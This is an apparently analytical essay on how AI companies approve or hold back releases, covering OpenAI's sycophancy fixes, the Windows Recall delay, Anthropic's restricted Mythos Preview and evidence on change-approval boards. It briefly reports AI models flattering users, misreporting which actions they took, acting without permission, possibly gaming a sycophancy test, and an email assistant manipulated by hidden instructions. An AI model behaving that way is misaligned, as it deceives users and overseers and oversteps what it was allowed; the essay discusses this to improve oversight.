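The developer Willison, in a blog post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, says the biggest mistake was putting automated tests and A/B results ahead of the testers' judgment. Willison is right about the final decision, because only the testers had noticed the fault during the review. A sycophancy test would catch the next flattering model, but it might miss a different problem. Expert testers can notice a problem before anyone has written a test for it, but that helps only if someone is required to act on what they find.

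OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was indirect or qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

OpenAI planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some models, so that interested users could try them and comment before launch. This might well have exposed the April problem, since the company's most vocal users complained as soon as they got the update. Users can also explain more in a written complaint than with a thumbs-down. But volunteers aren't typical users, and enthusiasts might miss what happens when someone in distress uses the model.

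OpenAI concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to explain the known limitations of even subtle updates. It had expected the April change to be subtle and wrote that it had not proactively announced it, although Altman posted about it on X that day. Companies that give minor changes a shorter review should base the risk tier for a change to a popular chatbot partly on how many people will get it, because a slight shift in tone can affect millions of conversations.

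In its promises, OpenAI did not say who decides whether a tester's concern is serious enough to block a launch. It could therefore treat behaviour as a blocking concern and still dismiss the next vague warning.

### Whether behaviour now blocks releases

OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy, and it published results in the GPT-5 system card in August 2025. On an offline test where lower is better, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users.

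These are large improvements, but the published figures don't show how common sycophancy still was. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the final test used similar scoring, part of the gain could have come from the model learning to score well on the test, which would repeat the April problem in a different form. Some outside evidence does support the improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it could not detect harmful patterns over longer conversations.

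In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted. The company also created new tests, including one for emotional reliance.

Two of OpenAI's 2026 system cards, for GPT-5.5 Instant in May and the GPT-5.6 update in August, give no separate sycophancy score. They report instead on simulated long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. *GPT 5.5*, a review of a related model's system card by the blogger thezvi, objects that such measures only test whether the model broke OpenAI's policy. They could miss sycophancy such as praise for a terrible business plan, which breaks no self-harm rule.

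OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes another conflict between measures. The table shows the share of responses that followed policy in the simulated conversations:

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

Only the fall for self-harm was statistically significant, but the failure rate there tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the model after seeing no increase in undesirable responses in online tests. It promised to monitor the model and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. It had made a similar promise in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), after a smaller decline on emotional reliance that was not statistically significant.

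This decision was easier to defend than the one in April 2025. The online tests measured bad responses instead of how many users were pleased, and the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult. The new model also did better on self-harm than the May version, which had scored 85.2%. But an online test can miss a rare harm. Suppose it covers 100,000 conversations, 100 of them about self-harm, and the rate of bad answers in those 100 rises from 1% to 3%. About one time in five, there would still be only one bad answer or none in the test. OpenAI doesn't report how many relevant conversations its online tests included, so outsiders can't judge how reassuring the result was.

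A clearer sign of change came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, the model was less prone to laziness than its predecessor but worse in two other ways: it was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission. If OpenAI had judged the model by a points total, the improvement on laziness might have made up for these faults.

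In April 2025 OpenAI mostly just tracked deception, but this time deception helped stop a launch. That is good evidence that OpenAI had changed its practice, although one case can't show how consistently it applies the new rule. The company was also under unusual pressure. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) describes the decision as coming amid a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents had breached outside systems. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*), but it published no threshold, so outsiders can't check how far the model fell short.

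User approval still mattered. Some people found GPT-5 stiff after GPT-4o and objected when OpenAI removed the older model, according to the data company Surge AI. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that aimed to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Such a target gives a team a reason to accept a little more flattery from the model.

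### The lawsuits

By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, filed one of them that August. Raine had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, so their case concerns more than the update OpenAI withdrew.

After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its guardrails could "degrade" in long conversations. A release test that covers only single answers could miss that kind of failure, so the simulated conversations in the 2026 system cards are a better check. The lawsuits could reveal internal records about how OpenAI tested and approved GPT-4o, much as New Mexico's case did for Meta's chatbots.

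### Would testers' doubts stop good releases?

Experts often dislike changes that turn out to be harmless, and some of OpenAI's testers worried about tone and style. If every objection blocked a launch, the company would hold back many good updates.

An invented example shows how serious this could be. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 updates have a serious behaviour fault. Testers raise doubts about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. A company could ignore the doubts, block every update that raises them, or run a short test aimed at the specific concern. Suppose the short test detects 90% of the faults it looks for and wrongly fails 10% of sound updates:

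| Rule | Faulty updates released | Sound updates blocked | Sound updates briefly delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore testers' doubts | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Block after any doubt | 10 | 190 | 0 |
| Test the concern and block if the update fails | 14 | 19 | 171 |

The objection is a good argument against giving every tester a permanent veto, but it does little to justify ignoring testers, because a short test catches most of the faulty updates while blocking far fewer sound ones. How much a delay matters depends on the feature, but OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so even a week's delay for each would have been a modest setback.

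In April 2025, the extra test could have used 200 requests to which an honest answer would disappoint the user, such as a request for praise of a hopeless business plan or for support in stopping a prescribed medicine. Reviewers could then have compared the old and new versions without knowing which was which. They would also have needed a fixed limit on flattering answers, because comparing the two versions would not have revealed a fault they shared.

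The short test still lets through four more faulty updates than the strict rule. That is reasonable for something minor, such as the kind of jokes a chatbot tells. But if a tester shows that a model encourages people to stop taking their medication, the team should fix the problem before launch, even if the model does well on the follow-up test.

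## Two releases held back: Windows Recall and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update only after it had reached every ChatGPT user, but Microsoft and Anthropic each stopped earlier. In June 2024 Microsoft postponed Windows Recall, a searchable record of what appears on a user's screen, after critics warned that it put private data at risk. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in other people's software.

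Microsoft could fix Recall and then release it. Anthropic had a harder problem because the skill that made Claude Mythos Preview dangerous also made it useful. Anthropic needed guardrails to control how people used that skill, and software makers needed time to repair their products before one of Anthropic's rivals released a similar model.

### Recall's first design

Recall takes regular snapshots of the screen, and AI on the PC analyses them so the user can search them later. Someone who remembers seeing a blue sofa online, but not which shop it was from, could type "blue sofa" to find the page. According to Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), the snapshots stay on the device, and Recall doesn't share them with Microsoft or the PC's other users. In early internal tests, some people found Recall much easier than searching their browser history.

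Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 and planned to release a preview on 18 June with its new Copilot+ PCs. Recall would have been on by default, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft announces Windows 11 24H2 is still coming despite Recall controversy*.

Keeping snapshots on the PC protects them from a breach at Microsoft, but not from someone who has broken into the PC. Within two weeks of the announcement, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont reported that Recall kept the text from its snapshots in a database that other software in the user's account could read. An intruder could therefore read a bank statement the user had opened weeks earlier, if Recall had saved it. The UK's data protection regulator also asked Microsoft what safeguards it had in place.

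On 7 June Microsoft promised several changes by the launch, which was 11 days away. Six days later it dropped the launch date and said the preview would go first to the Windows Insider Program, whose members test unfinished versions of Windows. TweakTown reports that Microsoft also withdrew a test version of Windows that contained Recall, then reissued it without the feature.

Microsoft first promised Insiders the preview "in the coming weeks", then said it would come in October, according to Neowin's *Windows 11 Recall feature for Copilot PCs won't start public testing*. It arrived on 22 November. Microsoft extended it to PCs with AMD and Intel processors on 6 December, according to the company's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). The general release began on 25 April 2025, ten months after the original date.

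### What the redesign fixed

Microsoft announced some of the guardrails in June 2024 and the rest that September, in Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture on Windows 11 Copilot+ PCs*. Each answers a particular objection, though most leave something open:

| Objection | Guardrail | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Recall would record people who had not chosen it | It stays off unless the user turns it on | Other people's messages still appear in the user's snapshots |
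| Anyone at an unlocked PC could browse the history | The user must sign in again to open it, normally with a face or fingerprint | A PIN works as a fallback, and a partner may know it |
| Malicious software could copy the history | Windows encrypts the snapshots and the search index, and handles them in an isolated area | Recall must still decrypt them when the user searches |
| Snapshots would contain passwords and card numbers | A filter, on by default, tries to leave them out | The filter misses some |
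| Some people did not want Recall on their PC at all | Users can remove it from Windows | Little, for those who remove it |

Microsoft also had an outside security firm review the design and try to break it. That was a sensible use of the delay, since outsiders had found the original weakness.

The filter was the weakest guardrail. When Tom's Hardware tested the preview in December 2024, the filter worked on the payment pages of two online shops, but Recall saved a card number typed into Notepad and a US Social Security number entered in a loan application. The Register tested Recall in August 2025, after the general release, and still found card numbers and passwords in the snapshots.

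A fairly good filter may not be enough. Suppose a user opens 200 screens a year that contain a password or card number, and the filter catches 95% of them. Recall would still save the other ten, and a thief needs only one. Encryption and the extra sign-in therefore matter more than the filter, because they protect the screens it misses.

A different weakness of the opt-in choice is that a person who turns Recall on also consents for everyone who messages them. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default, so that Recall could not save its users' conversations. Microsoft could have reduced this problem by leaving messaging apps out of Recall unless the user added them.

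Even with these gaps, the hold was justified. The released version was much safer than the one Microsoft had planned to ship, and nobody depended on Recall in the meantime. But the original design had come within days of launch despite Microsoft's internal review. The company would have avoided months of embarrassment by commissioning the outside review before the announcement.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

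Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, gives the model's cybersecurity skills as the main reason for the restriction. In tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Those skills could help defenders find and repair flaws, but could also help attackers break in.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme giving selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, lists examples of software flaws the model found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The maintainers have since fixed both.

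Microsoft could encrypt Recall's snapshots without making the feature less useful, but a version of Mythos Preview that couldn't find security flaws would not help people trying to repair them. Anthropic therefore restricted who could use the model instead of redesigning it, much as NAVER's 2024 matrix limited some systems to authorised users.

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by nearly every available measure, meaning that it usually behaved as the company intended, so disobedience was not the main concern. But the model's skill made its rare lapses more worrying. Before giving an early version to staff on 24 February, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review for the first time, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems.

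### Who got access, and who did not

Project Glasswing began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Participants could use the model only for cybersecurity.

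Choosing software makers over their customers made sense because a hospital can rarely fix the program that runs its scanners, while the company that wrote it can send a fix to every hospital that uses it. The developer Willison, who was not among the partners, called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

Power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware were poorly represented in the first group, as Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged on 2 June. The company then added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

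Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools. The 200 or so partners were 0.1% of that group, even if it numbered only 200,000. A local water company with its own control software could do little except wait for the general release and install other companies' updates promptly.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

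The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software within about a month, according to a 22 May update in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Progress was slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects:

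| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Model's estimate of serious flaws | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Serious flaws fixed | 75 |

The row for reported flaws includes some that Anthropic sent without human review at maintainers' request. Human reviewers confirmed that 91% of the flaws they checked were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Those are good results for an automated search, but people still need to check the reports. If maintainers had received all 6,202 unchecked, they might have treated more than 2,000 less serious or nonexistent problems as emergencies.

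Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to maintainers, who had fixed 97, or 6%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. It was still early in the 90 days it normally allows before publishing a flaw, maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers. The first two reasons mean the count made progress look worse than it was, but the third limits how fast flaws can be fixed.

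Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The company put the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks, but an average of completed repairs leaves out the flaws that have gone unfixed the longest.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier complained that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust claims it wouldn't document. He also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had a legitimate reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, because they would help attackers. It partly answered the complaint about documentation by publishing hashes, short codes calculated from the withheld descriptions. Once Anthropic releases a description, anyone can use its hash to check that the text hasn't been changed.

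Schneier's doubt about the model's abilities is harder to defend. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks. The Firefox comparison is weaker evidence, because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

The low number of repairs affects how long the hold needs to last. Suppose a model finds 100 serious flaws a week and maintainers can fix 40. After 26 weeks, the backlog would be 1,560. If the company paid engineers to fix another 30 a week, it would be 780 instead. Giving the model to more searchers would add to the backlog. A company that holds back a model to give others time to prepare should therefore fund repairs from the first day and track how many flaws people have fixed.

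The flaws existed before anyone reported them, so a backlog does not mean the search was a mistake. But many of the flaws in it will still be unfixed when attackers get a comparable model.

### Whether the rules required the hold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company has said it will take further precautions. Anthropic sets its thresholds in a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. The system card includes a footnote stating that this policy did not require the restriction on Mythos Preview. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has four thresholds, none of them for cybersecurity:

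| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as its current "ASL-3" protections |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least that strong to more uses |
| Being able to sabotage high-stakes work in ways that raise the odds of a later catastrophe | Publish the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring in place and the overall risk |
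| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Greatly strengthen security, monitor all critical AI development and get an outside review |

Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment only when a model has crossed the threshold for AI research and one of two other conditions holds. The first is that Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them.

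Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped alone, careless ones would set the pace. This is a real problem for risks that depend on the whole industry, but every developer can make the same argument, and then nobody stops. The argument also does not apply to most product features. If a rival releases an email assistant that leaks data, that does not justify releasing another one.

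OpenAI has taken a more direct approach. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework tracks cybersecurity alongside biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement. It has two levels:

| Level | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model could make existing routes to severe harm easier | OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before release |
| Critical | The model could open new routes to severe harm | OpenAI needs safeguards during development too, and must halt further development until it has specified them |

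"Severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A group of senior safety staff advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The framework also has a competitor clause, which allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

Under those definitions, Mythos Preview would almost certainly have reached High for cybersecurity. It might have reached Critical, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. One company's rules could therefore have required safeguards, or even a halt, for a model that the other company was free to release or hold back.

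Anthropic used that discretion well, and its policy now explicitly allows it to pause a model when no rule requires it to. But a written cyber threshold would have been better, because outsiders can't tell when a company decides not to use its discretion.

Critics also questioned whether Anthropic had followed the rules that did apply. Its policy required it to publish a discussion of the risks when it released a significantly more capable model. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos* points out that launch partners had used the model for weeks before the discussion appeared on 7 April. Anthropic might reply that a private trial is not a release. A company can avoid this dispute by writing down whether giving outside testers access counts as a release. For most features it should, since testers can cause or suffer harm just as other users can.

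### How the hold ended

Anthropic never planned to release Mythos Preview itself to the public. Its exit condition covered "Mythos-class" models, meaning those with similar abilities, and required new safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Anthropic planned to try these safeguards first on a less capable model, which was a good way to find mistakes while they would do less harm.

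On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have strong enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. By the end of that month, a Mythos-class model was generally available. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said stronger cyber safeguards were in place by then. They may have been nearly ready on 2 June. But Anthropic had not published a threshold for them, so outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had met the condition or the company had relaxed it.

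Anthropic released the new model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to trusted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing.

The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models under export controls. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations with the government's approval. Partners that relied on the model for security work therefore lost it for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's exit condition. Anyone who joins a restricted release should keep an alternative ready.

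In October Anthropic replaced the single partner group with three levels of access, and security teams could apply for the one that suited their work. By late November it was offering Mythos 5.2 to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, while the public could use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with more safeguards. By default, Anthropic kept data from Mythos users for 30 days to look for misuse.

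The safeguards appear to make little difference to ordinary users. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. This suggests that a company can restrict a dangerous skill without making the rest of the model much worse, but one test can't show how often the safeguards block legitimate requests, especially from programmers trying to repair security flaws.

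Defenders had only a short head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. By October, Constantin reports, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Holding a model back becomes less useful as rivals catch up, so what partners do in the first few weeks matters most.

### What a workable hold needs

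On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced more delays in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage on releases. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests and answers, were not yet good enough for those models. It had also limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

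Reports disagree on what Anthropic delayed by six weeks. Johnson describes a delayed release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes delayed training. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic delayed both, and that the six weeks apply to training.

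A hold needs a stated reason, an exit condition, an owner, a review date and, where possible, some access in the meantime. The three holds had these to different degrees:

| | Recall, 2024 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | New frontier models, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Security and quality | Cyber skills that attackers could misuse | Misuse classifiers not good enough |
| Exit condition | Meet Microsoft's "high standards" | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs | Better classifiers |
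| Owner | No named person | Unclear, because the policy had no cyber threshold | Unclear for the release pause |
| Review date | None, and the preview date slipped | A public report due within 90 days | January, though perhaps only for training |
| Access meanwhile | None for five months, then Windows Insiders | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Limited use by employees for one model |

The reason for holding a release should identify the work that would end the hold. A team given the reason "misuse classifiers not good enough" knows what to improve. "Security and quality" could describe almost any delay, although Microsoft's list of changes made its reason much clearer.

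None of the three had an exit condition that an outsider could check. Anthropic could have required, for example, that no more than ten of 10,000 harmful test requests get a useful answer, and that the safeguards block no more than 100 of 10,000 ordinary programming requests. The second limit matters because a filter that refuses everything would meet the first. The company could keep the requests secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass, and let an outside tester report the result.

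The owner of a hold should be a named person who can lift it and must explain the decision. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on catastrophic risks. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing. This arrangement is clear, and Anthropic could extend it to holds based on other risks.

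On the review date, the owner should have to release the feature, extend the hold with a new date and reason, or cancel it. Without that rule, a hold can continue without anyone deciding that it should. Microsoft kept giving Insiders new dates for the Recall preview, but the dates didn't show which problems remained. A release deadline would be worse, because a team could meet it by shipping unfinished guardrails.

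Access during a hold should suit its purpose. Microsoft needed people to find faults in Recall, so volunteers were a good choice as long as they understood that the feature would record their screens. Anthropic needed people to repair software and had to keep the model away from attackers, so it vetted its partners and restricted what they could do. If a company held back the email assistant because hidden instructions could make it send private data, the company could still let customers use the drafting tool with sending switched off.

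## What release approval costs

Delaying a feature is worthwhile when the expected harm the delay prevents exceeds the benefit people lose in the meantime. A company needs four numbers to compare them: the feature's weekly benefit, the length of the delay, the size of the possible loss, and how much the delay lowers the chance of that loss.

Suppose the email assistant is worth $50,000 a week, so a four-week review costs $200,000. If the review cuts the chance of a serious incident from 6% to 2%, it prevents 4% of the loss on average:

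| Loss from an incident | Expected harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net result of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $80,000 | $200,000 | −$120,000 |
| $20 million | $800,000 | $200,000 | +$600,000 |

The review breaks even if an incident would cause a loss of $5 million. For the $2 million incident, it would pay for itself only if it took 11 days or less. This supports using risk tiers, because whether the same review is worth its cost depends on the feature.

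The least certain number is the drop in the chance of an incident from 6% to 2%. If the review lowers the chance by only one percentage point, it just breaks even on the $20 million incident. A company can't observe this drop directly, but it can count how many reviews led a team to fix a serious fault. A review that leads to no changes helps only if the team was more careful because it expected the review.

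### What the sum leaves out

The $2 million might cover only the company's refunds and legal fees. If customers lose another $6 million that nobody repays, the review prevents $320,000 of harm and is worth the wait. The estimated benefit of release can also be too low, because the $50,000 in weekly sales does not include the time the assistant saves its users.

Some harms are also permanent. Unlike a wrong invoice, a leaked medical letter can't be put right once a stranger has read it. A company can still release a delayed feature next month, so the sum undervalues waiting when the harm is irreversible and better evidence will arrive soon.

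One reason to release earlier is to learn from how customers use the feature. Reviewers work with test messages, but a few hundred customers may reveal a problem that no test covered. A staged rollout lets the team learn some of this at lower risk.

If the company gives the assistant to 10% of users for a week before releasing it to everyone, it loses 90% of one week's benefit, or $45,000. If the trial exposes two in three faults, the chance of a full-scale incident again falls from 6% to 2%. Each fault the trial catches still harms a tenth of the users, at a tenth of the full cost.

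| Option | Benefit lost | Net result, $2 million incident | Net result, $20 million incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Four-week review | $200,000 | −$120,000 | +$600,000 |
| One week at 10% of users | $45,000 | +$27,000 | +$675,000 |

The staged rollout is the better choice in both columns, but only if the fault appears within a week. Attackers may take months to notice a new assistant and start hiding instructions in emails. If the trial exposes only one fault in three, its net gain on the $20 million incident falls to $315,000, and the review becomes the better choice. A small trial also offers little protection when one malicious user can do all the damage.

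### Does outside approval prevent failures?

These sums assume that reviews catch faults. Some evidence on this comes from ordinary software, where many companies require a change advisory board, a committee outside the development team, to approve changes before release.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) reports a survey of almost 1,000 people who work in or closely with technology. DORA is a research programme on software delivery, now part of Google Cloud. It recruited people through email lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample probably leans towards organisations that already use modern release methods. DORA sorted the respondents' teams into four groups using four measures. The top and bottom groups were far apart:

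| Measure | Elite performers | Low performers |
|---|---|---|
| How often the team releases changes | Several times a day | Between once a month and once every six months |
| Time from finished code to release | Less than a day | One to six months |
| Time to restore service after a failure | Less than an hour | One week to one month |
| Share of changes that cause a failure | 0–15% | 46–60% |

Respondents whose organisation required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. But only 12% of the sample were low performers, so at most about 31% of the respondents with formal approval could have been. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be elite performers, which suggests that a company can benefit from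 simply explaining its rules better.

One sentence in the 2019 report, taken literally, links formal approval to fewer failures. It is probably a mistake, because it conflicts with the report's next paragraph and with *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by members of the same research team. *Accelerate* reports no correlation between outside approval and the failure rate, in a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

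DORA also tested, and found support for, an explanation of how approval could make releases riskier. Slow approval leads teams to release changes in large batches. If each change has a 2% chance of causing a failure, a batch of 40 has a 55% chance of containing at least one bad change. Batching doesn't alter the total number of bad changes, but engineers now have 40 changes to check when a release fails, and a rollback removes the good changes too.

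### Why the survey can't settle the cause

The 2019 survey measured approval and performance at the same time, so it can't show which came first. A company may set up an approval board after a bad outage, and DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after release problems.

This could make a useful board look harmful. Suppose fragile systems fail after 30% of changes without a board and 20% with one, while sturdy systems have no board and fail after 10%. A survey would find twice the failure rate where boards exist, even though the boards had prevented a third of the failures in the fragile systems.

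Company size may also matter. DORA found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse. It suggested heavy approval processes and tangled older systems as possible reasons, but the survey can't fully separate the two.

*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a report by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, draws on records of more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Of all changes, 1.6% caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected nothing all year.

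The higher failure rate doesn't prove that the boards were useless, since major changes are harder to get right. The approval rate also has two possible explanations: the boards may have approved everything without much scrutiny, or teams may have prepared carefully because they expected questions. Counting the changes that boards sent back for more work would help distinguish the two.

However, the FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. Firms that made small, frequent releases also did better than those with long release cycles. Both findings are correlations, but together they suggest that a stable process and frequent releases can coexist.

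DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with automated tests to catch faults early and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. This is sensible for AI features too, but a colleague on the same team may share its blind spots. The software measures also cover only part of what a launch scorecard needs to assess. For example, Windows Recall could have run without an outage and still left bank statements open to thieves.

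DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023* (2023) linked faster code reviews to 50% higher delivery performance. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) associated AI adoption with faster delivery but less stable releases. In its announcement of the 2025 results, Google Cloud (2025) argued that a larger volume of changes leads to instability when a company lacks strong automated testing and fast feedback.

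The 2025 report can't be used to update the 2.6 figure because DORA had dropped the low-to-elite groups, as the analyst firm RedMonk explains. Circei, whose company sells tools for measuring software teams, says in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (2026) that there will be no 2026 survey. The best-known numbers on outside approval therefore date from before AI wrote much of the code.

### When reviewers can't keep up

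AI can produce work faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

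Output per developer roughly doubled by April 2026. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The company relied on automated reviewers to fill the gap:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

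People still reviewed more code than before. If the percentages and the volume figures have the same starting point, the number of pull requests with a human review more than doubled, while the number without one grew about ninefold.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is encouraging, but He and colleagues warn that many defects, incidents and maintenance problems do not show up as reversals. They also studied only one company, which had generous AI budgets. The review figures come from a before-and-after comparison, so they can't isolate the effect of automated review.

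Human review also took longer for pull requests the company labelled as AI-written. They took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They went through no more rounds of revision, so reviewers may need extra time even when the code doesn't need extra revisions. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds.

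*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes pull requests outpacing human reviewers across organisations, and a dispute over whether to keep human review at all. The software company StrongDM tells its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

Human review has held up better in some places. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author consistently reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it.

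Launch reviewers face the same arithmetic. Microsoft's generative AI reviews nearly doubled between 2024 and the year to June 2026. In a simple queueing model, where features arrive at random and reviews vary in length, a team that can review 50 features a week has these average times:

| Features arriving per week | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 40 | Half a working day |
| 45 | One working day |
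| 49 | Five working days |

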